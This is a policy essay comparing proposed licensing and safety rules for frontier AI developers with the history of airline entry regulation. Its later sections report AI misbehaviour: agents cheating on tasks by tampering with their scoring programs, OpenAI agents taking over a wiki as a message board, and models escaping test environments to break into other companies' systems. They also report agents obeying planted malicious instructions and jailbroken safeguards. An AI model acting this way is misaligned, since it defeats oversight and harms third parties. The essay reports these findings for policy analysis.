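| Rule | Who has the main duties | Main requirements | Permission to start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Not required |
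| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Register, publish a framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Registration only |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Not required |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Developers of models presumed to pose "systemic risk," generally above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report incidents | Notification only |

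Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) describes the three state laws as transparency legislation. They mostly require companies to disclose their safety practices, not to meet a particular safety standard. Illinois also brings in auditors, but they check companies that are already operating. A first violation in New York can cost up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be covered.

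The EU law comes closest to controlling entry. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could keep a company out of the European market. But it does not approve models in advance, so it could use this power only after officials had found a problem.

The revenue threshold in the state laws exempts most newcomers from the heaviest duties, which is good for competition. But it would also exempt a company that used several billion dollars from investors to train a frontier model before it had sold anything. SB 53 does place some lighter duties on smaller frontier developers. The FAA made a similar compromise when it let small commuter aircraft fly under looser rules than large jets.

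A bipartisan draft in Congress could soon change the rules again. It would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Amodei thinks a federal law should instead be "a floor rather than a ceiling," leaving states free to be stricter.

### From licenses to the power to block training

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems, but Congress did not create one. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues published later that year, called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to make developers comply. One option it considered was "licensure regimes for frontier AI models."

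In June 2026 Amodei revived the idea in a different form, proposing that AI regulation follow the FAA's example. A qualified outside organization would test every model above a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This would be closer to the FAA's approval of an aircraft design than to its approval of an airline, because the test would apply to the model, not the company's finances or managers.

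In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers also needed to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Later that month, the companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight in the White House accord. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

On 30 November Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation but rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable." The commentator Michael Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, set out the details in his newsletter. According to Parekh (2026), the plan has these parts:

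- Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, not just before they sold it.
- Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would examine the model, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, much as bank examiners do.
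- A developer would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one.
- An agency could hold back a model that reached a dangerous level of capability without safeguards to match.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day version on its own models.

Parekh thinks two of these principles together amount to something close to "a license to train." That seems right for the most capable models, since a company must be able to train one to compete at the frontier. The plan would still differ from the CAB's need test, because the regulator would consider only whether a model was safe enough. But capability thresholds would give officials far more discretion than a fixed checklist. Amodei wants a defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and the market's openness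 would depend largely on how well that process worked.

Other industry leaders also want limits but disagree about who should enforce them. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that the essay gave the government no role in enforcing those limits, whereas Altman had proposed a licensing agency in 2023. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and co-founded Inflection, said that "there is no path forward without regulation."

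### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" since at least 2025. He means the company is using fear of AI to obtain rules only rich companies can afford to follow. The Decoder linked the original accusation to Anthropic's support for SB 53. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the accusation "perplexing."

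In his main argument, written after the November essay, Sacks called testing and audits "fixed costs that big labs can absorb," especially when those labs sell a single family of models. A company that makes fifty customized models for fifty clients might have to pay for fifty sets of tests. He also predicted in August that an agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval," while Chinese developers faced no such delay.

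The strength of this objection depends mostly on which models the rules cover. In October Sacks attacked a bill that would treat any model above 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and which he said Anthropic had written. In his post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies." The table uses the same chip prices as before and assumes, for illustration, that complying costs $10 million per model.

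| Operations used in training | Chip rental | $10 million as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (threshold in the disputed bill and the EU law) | $14 million | 72% |
| 10²⁶ (threshold in SB 53) | $140 million | 7% |
| 10²⁷ (leading models) | $1.4 billion | 0.7% |

The cost of testing is unlikely to keep out a newcomer training a model with 10²⁷ operations, because anyone who can pay for the training can pay for the tests. But it could completely shut out a small company whose model is just above 10²⁵. More companies will also cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, which supports Sacks's warning that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley."

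Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors." Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. This answers Sacks's general charge well, but it is a weaker answer to his complaint about 10²⁵ operations unless the bill also has a revenue threshold or some other exemption.

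Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ could exempt dangerous models. Developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computation, so a model well below the frontier today may be as dangerous as the best model of a few years ago. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and modify. A capability threshold avoids using computation as a stand-in for danger, but someone has to test each model to find out whether it meets the threshold. Even a cheap first test would therefore apply to many more companies than the full rules did.

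Amodei runs a company that could gain from keeping rivals out, and Sacks is a venture capitalist whose profession depends on startups. Airline executives welcomed the controls of 1938, and the CAB then protected them from new competitors for forty years, so it is reasonable to be suspicious when large companies ask for regulation. But we can't judge a rule's effects from the motives of the companies that support it. Jeremy Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, observes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He acknowledges that big chains can find compliance easier, but the example shows that a market can have safety rules and still have many firms.

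Sacks has also questioned the need for such rules. He suggested in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fears about AI were overblown, saying, "I think this is becoming a panic."

### Open models and the limits of a license

Advocates of open models worry most that strict rules would close the cheapest way into the industry. Sacks argued in July that treating Chinese open models as the product of stolen intellectual property would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, because so many developers build on them. He has also said that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize." According to Parekh, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei all year over China and open models. Nvidia sells more chips if more companies train and run models.

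Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. This is difficult because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas the FAA can ground an airline that becomes unsafe. A regulator would have to find any problem before release, so a strict test might be hardest on developers who give their models away and earn little from them.

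A license for American developers would not remove foreign models from the market either. Axios reported in June that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity in two separate evaluations. If the United States blocked a domestic model for being too good at cyberattacks, a foreign model with similar abilities might still be available to download. Preventing that would mean restricting the use of foreign models too, and startups such as Thinking Machines and Cursor would then lose one thing that had made entry affordable.

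## What the airline record suggests would happen if entry rules for AI developers changed

People who compare AI with aviation usually want to know how flying became so safe. Hunt (2020), in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, used aviation as a case study in AI safety standards. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, described its lesson as a measured approach that starts with less critical uses. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Stratospheric safety standards* suggests aviation as a model for regulating AI in health care. James Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, recommends that AI companies learn from how airlines share safety data. Amodei's June 2026 proposal was modeled on the FAA.

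Those comparisons are about safety rules, which Congress left in place in 1978. Congress changed who could enter the business, so the airline record is better evidence about entry. The table applies this record to three possible changes for AI developers. Evidence is "strong" if the airlines showed the effect directly and the same mechanism should work in AI, "moderate" if one of those is doubtful, and "weak" if both are.

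| Outcome | License only where regulators see a need | Safety certificate, open to anyone who passes | Repeal or narrowing of current duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of frontier developers | Stays the same or falls (strong) | Little change at the frontier, fewer just above the legal threshold (moderate) | Little change (moderate) |
| Failures | Rare (moderate) | Common (moderate) | Common (moderate) |
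| Eventual concentration | Same few companies, though the leaders' share may fall (weak) | High (weak) | High (weak) |
| Safety practice at entrants | Few entrants to judge, unclear effect on the rest (weak) | Problems appear mostly after approval, as companies grow (moderate) | Less disclosure, perhaps less testing (weak) |

### A license based on need

Under a need test, a company that wanted to train a frontier model would have to persuade an agency that the country needed another developer. The main current proposals don't include such a test. But a safety test with vague standards could come to resemble one if officials started to consider how a new model would affect existing companies.

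The best-supported prediction in the table is that few newcomers would get in. The CAB admitted no new trunk carrier in forty years, for a reason that has little to do with aviation. Existing companies can come to a hearing and list the sales they would lose, but the future customers of a company that doesn't exist yet have no reason to attend.

Failures would probably be rare, because an agency that has chosen the companies in an industry looks bad when one collapses. The CAB helped weak airlines by giving them profitable routes and approving mergers. An AI agency would have no routes to award, so it might have to rely on mergers, government contracts or subsidies.

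Keeping newcomers out does not necessarily make the largest companies more dominant. The four largest airlines' share of traffic fell under the CAB, partly because it could give routes to smaller trunk carriers. An agency regulating AI developers might not get the same result without a similar way to divide up customers.

The effect on safety is hardest to predict. Airlines protected from price competition spent much of their extra income on more flights. Protected AI developers might spend theirs on larger training runs, in which case a licensing requirement would reduce the number of companies without slowing the race between them. But if protected airlines did exceed the FAA's safety standards, as Albert Casey of American Airlines claimed, protected AI developers may also spend more on safety. The accident record can't show whether protection made airlines safer, because new technology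 was making flying safer at the same time.

### A safety certificate with open entry

Deregulation in 1978 removed a test of whether new airlines were needed. AI developers face no such test, so a certificate would add a requirement to a market that is already open. The wave of new airlines after 1978 is therefore no reason to expect a wave of new AI developers. It does show that many firms can enter a market that requires a demanding safety certificate.

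The cost of testing would probably keep few companies out of frontier development, since it would be small compared with the cost of training. Delay could matter more. If a model sells well for only six months before a rival overtakes it, a four-month review uses up most of that time. But if every developer waits equally long, their relative positions don't change much. A newcomer is worse off only if experienced companies get through the review faster, which is likely if they already know the testers and what the testers want.

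The agency could also struggle to keep up with new models. An airline needs one certificate to start, but AI developers release new models all the time. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, lists four new models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI between 12 and 18 November 2026. In the 1980s, demand for certificates crowded out FAA inspections, and an AI agency under the same pressure might neglect models already in use.

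A safety certificate doesn't protect a company from failure. Most of the first new airlines were gone by 1990, although all of them had passed the FAA's checks. AI developers that fail may lose more than failed airlines did, because they can't recover what they spent on training. The prospect of that loss should also discourage some companies from entering, so there could be fewer failures than in the airline industry even if the failure rate is just as high.

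Open entry also did not prevent four airlines from ending up with about three-quarters of the market, though this took decades and owed a lot to hubs and lenient merger reviews. AI developers have no hubs, but a company that uses its best model to build the next one may gain a similar advantage from its size. The airline record is a good reason to doubt that open entry will prevent market concentration, but it is not a basis for predicting how many AI developers will remain.

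New airlines' incident rates peaked in their second and third years, not their first. If AI developers follow the same pattern, a check before the first release will come too early. A company might pass with 50 employees and one chatbot, then two years later have millions of customers and AI agents that can spend those customers' money. A second review when the company or its products change that much would be more likely to catch problems.

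### Repealing or narrowing existing duties

Airline deregulation is poor evidence about the effects of repealing safety duties, because Congress didn't repeal any. AI developers could lose such duties mainly if a federal law overrode the state laws or if legislators raised the thresholds so that the laws covered fewer companies.

Either change would probably have little effect on entry, because the state laws don't require developers to get permission to start and exempt most newcomers from the heaviest duties. The cost of computing power would remain the main barrier.

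The effect of entry rules on safety depends on how much developers would do without them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the companies' voluntary safety system has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place. It draws on the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has outside experts grade the leading developers. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models come close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

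A made-up example shows why competition has this effect. Two developers can each run an extra safety test that costs $100 million in delayed sales but reduces the expected cost of an accident by $200 million. If only one of them runs the test, it also loses $300 million in sales to its rival.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | Gains $100 million | Loses $200 million |
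| Developer skips the test | Gains $300 million | No change |

Each developer does better by skipping the test, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both tested. A law requiring the test solves this problem, and repealing the law would bring the problem back.

The current state laws, however, mostly require disclosure, so repealing them would not remove a testing requirement. But developers might publish less. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Incident reports would be a greater loss. Researchers could compare new and old airlines only because the government still required both to report their accidents and traffic after deregulation.

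### How AI developers differ from airlines

Most victims of a plane crash are usually on board, and federal investigators count them. An AI system can harm people who have never used it and who may not know what caused the harm. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before it became public, which is longer than an airline could have kept a crash quiet.

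The airline record may understate the need for AI safety rules. Passengers did not avoid an airline for long after a crash, although their own safety was at stake. AI systems can also harm people who never chose to use them, and those people can't respond by switching to a competitor.

The number of developers may also affect safety in a way that the number of airlines did not. If ten airlines share the flights that five used to operate, the number of flights on which something can go wrong stays the same. But suppose each frontier developer has a 0.1 percent chance every year of causing a disaster that affects everyone. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 0.5 percent a year with five developers and about 1 percent with ten. Nobody knows the real figures, and more developers might also find more ways to prevent disasters, but this argument for limiting entry has no equivalent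 in the airline debate.

#### Who builds the technology

A new airline in 1981 could buy a used Boeing 737 whose design the FAA had approved and other airlines had flown for years. Its safety problems were mostly in training, maintenance and management. A new frontier developer has those problems too, but it also builds the technology. The safety gap between new and established AI developers could therefore be wider than the 50 percent difference in incident rates between new and established airlines in the 1990s.

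Aircraft manufacturing may be a better comparison for these companies. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, although no agency requires a new manufacturer to show that it is needed. Development costs probably explain the small number of manufacturers more than certification does. Still, the comparison suggests that a strict test for each new AI model could leave even fewer frontier developers than there are large airlines.

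A startup that adapts an existing open model is more like an airline that buys its aircraft. The difference is that no government agency has approved the original model, and further training can remove its safeguards.

#### Foreign competitors

The CAB could keep fares high partly because foreign airlines were not allowed to fly domestic routes. American companies can already download Chinese models, which are not far behind American ones. In spring 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as an American model from six months earlier. On cyber tasks the gap was four months.

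Foreign models would limit what protected American developers could charge, much as PSA and Southwest exposed the high fares of the airlines under the CAB's control. A need test would be fully effective only if the government also restricted foreign models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that American companies already use them widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The report compares the models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, and which later took years to remove.

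Foreign models could also offset the safety gained from a certificate. Suppose Chinese models have 10 percent of the US market and are 12 times as easy for attackers to manipulate as American ones. If the risk from an American model is 1, the average risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1. Now suppose a certificate halves the risk from American models but delays them or raises their price. If that increases the Chinese share to 14 percent, the average is 0.86 × 0.5 + 0.14 × 12 = 2.1, and the gain disappears. The estimates of road deaths after 1978 rest on the same logic, because stricter rules for flying can make people less safe if they drive instead.

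The market shares here are invented, and the 12-fold figure comes from a test of one developer's models in 2025. An average is also the wrong measure for deliberate misuse, because a criminal can pick the model with the weakest safeguards.

#### What happens after a failure

Braniff's aircraft sat in Dallas after it closed until a certified airline wanted them, but open models stay on other people's computers after their developer closes, with nobody left to fix the faults that users find.

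The problem is smaller for a developer that keeps its models on its own servers, because it can switch them off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. But in a bankruptcy, the model may be the most valuable asset the creditors can sell. An airline's creditors can't carry passengers on its planes without another certificate. A certificate for AI developers would offer similar protection only if the buyer of a model also needed one.

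### Do newer AI developers do less safety work?

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest comparison of developers. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. The institute averaged their grades across six areas, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

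| Developer | Started | Home country | Published safety framework | Answered the institute's survey | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | US | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | US | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | UK, with a US owner | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | 2004 | US | Yes | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | China | No | Yes | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | China | No | No | 0.87 |
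| xAI | 2023 | US | Yes | No | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | China | No | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 2023 | France | No | No | 0.33 |

The institute emphasizes that the three companies with failing grades come from three different continents. They are also the three youngest, and the only companies in the table that would count as new under GAO's five-year definition of a new airline. Their average score is 0.48, compared with 1.67 for the other six. If age made no difference, the three youngest of the nine companies would have a 1 in 84 chance of taking the bottom three places.

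That is suggestive, but nine companies is a very small sample, and it is easy to find a pattern after seeing the scores. Anthropic is the fourth-youngest company and has the highest score, so safety practice doesn't simply improve with age. As Moses and Savage pointed out about airlines, a new company may spend more on safety to build a reputation.

Country explains only some of the differences in score. The American developers mostly score higher than the Chinese ones, but the youngest company in each country also has that country's lowest score. Money explains less. Z.ai had only $105 million in revenue in 2025, but it scored the same as Alibaba Cloud, which is part of a far larger company, and higher than xAI, which had raised billions of dollars. These comparisons don't test whether a developer cuts back on safety when its own finances get worse, as Rose found airlines did.

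The scores measure openness as well as safety work. Companies decide what to publish, and none of the three youngest answered the survey. Some indicators reward agreement with the institute's views, such as support for a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A published framework may also have little effect. xAI has one, but the reviewers found that nothing in it connects a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

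#### Government tests of Chinese models

Testing models directly depends less on what a company chooses to reveal. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. The testers measured how often an AI agent followed malicious instructions planted by an attacker, and how often a model answered harmful requests when the user tried a common trick to bypass its safeguards.

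On average, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents using the leading American models. The same model answered 94 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. These differences are too large to dismiss, even though the Commerce Department had an interest in the result and its secretary announced it as proof that "American AI dominates."

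They do not show that DeepSeek's youth was the cause, because DeepSeek is also Chinese and publishes its weights. CAISI's July 2026 test of Z.ai helps separate these factors, because Z.ai is also Chinese and publishes its weights but is four years older than DeepSeek. Its model seemed harder to manipulate than the other Chinese open models CAISI had tested, and it answered fewer sensitive biology questions, though still many more than the American models did. It also refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack.

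This is what we would expect if experience helps. But it is a comparison of two companies, and Z.ai's model was also newer.

Open models are at a disadvantage in such tests anyway. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own computers, without any filters the companies might add on their own services, while the American companies' filters stayed on. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) uses a similar method for its new safety index, because a determined attacker could download an open model and run it without filters. This method is a sensible way to measure the danger, but not to judge how hard a developer has worked on safety.

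#### Cheating and escapes

Gray Swan's researchers got a different ranking when they measured how often AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scored their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results.

| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
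| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

xAI, a new company, did badly, but Google, one of the oldest and richest, did worse with one of its models. FAR.AI, a safety research group, found a similar split in July 2026. In its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported breaking the safeguards of an xAI model and a Google model for under $300 each, while models from Anthropic and OpenAI held.

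Results also varied greatly between models from the same company, with Opus 5 cheating more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. An airline's maintenance and training are likely to be much the same from one flight to the next, so its record is a more useful guide to its next flight than a developer's record may be to its next model. That supports testing each model, as Amodei proposes, rather than giving a company a certificate that covers everything it releases.

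Good scores have not prevented serious incidents either. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how models from the two companies escaped their test environments in July and broke into other companies' systems. These developers have some of the most capable models and run many tests, so they have more opportunities for this kind of accident. A fair comparison would divide incidents by the amount of use, as airline researchers divide accidents by departures.

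The youngest developers seem to do less safety work, or at least to show less of it. It is far less certain whether their models cause more harm. The evidence on new airlines had the same weakness, since it was much stronger for incidents than for deaths.

### What would confirm or refute these predictions

The table lists observations that would help to test the main predictions if one of the three changes took place.

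| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A need test keeps newcomers out | No new company gets a license in five years, although several pass the safety checks | The agency regularly licenses companies that compete with existing ones |
| A need test raises prices | Licensed models cost much more than equally capable foreign ones | Prices stay close to those of foreign models |
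| A certificate has little effect on entry at the frontier | Companies keep entering at about the same rate as before | Entry falls sharply in the US but not in countries without a certificate |
| A certificate discourages companies just above the threshold | Many developers train models just below it | Models are spread evenly on both sides |
| Problems appear after approval | New developers' incident rates peak in their second or third year | Their rates are highest in the first year, or no higher than older companies' |
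| Most certified newcomers disappear | More than half close or sell themselves within ten years | Most are still independent |
| Repeal reduces safety work | Developers drop tests and publish less, while outside testers find more faults | Practices stay the same |
| Repeal has little effect on entry | The number of developers stays on its earlier trend | Several new frontier developers start soon afterward and name the repeal as a reason |

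Some of these tests would be quick. For example, developers close to a threshold could react within months, and a researcher would only need to know how much computation each model used.

Comparing incident rates would take longer. Suppose an established developer reports 10 incidents a year and a new one reports 15 for the same amount of use. A study would need about eight years of data from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Four new and four old companies could provide that in two years. If companies reported only the most serious tenth of these incidents, the study would need about 78 years of data from each group, which would take the same eight companies almost two decades. A reporting law that covers minor incidents would therefore let researchers test the airline prediction soon enough for legislators to act on the result.

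Researchers will find it harder to identify a comparison group outside the rules for AI developers than for airlines. Michael Levine could compare fares inside and outside the CAB's control because some airlines flew only within California. AI developers sell the same models everywhere, so a law in one large state tends to change what they do in all the others. The best available comparison may be between developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws, but probably only a handful of companies are near it.
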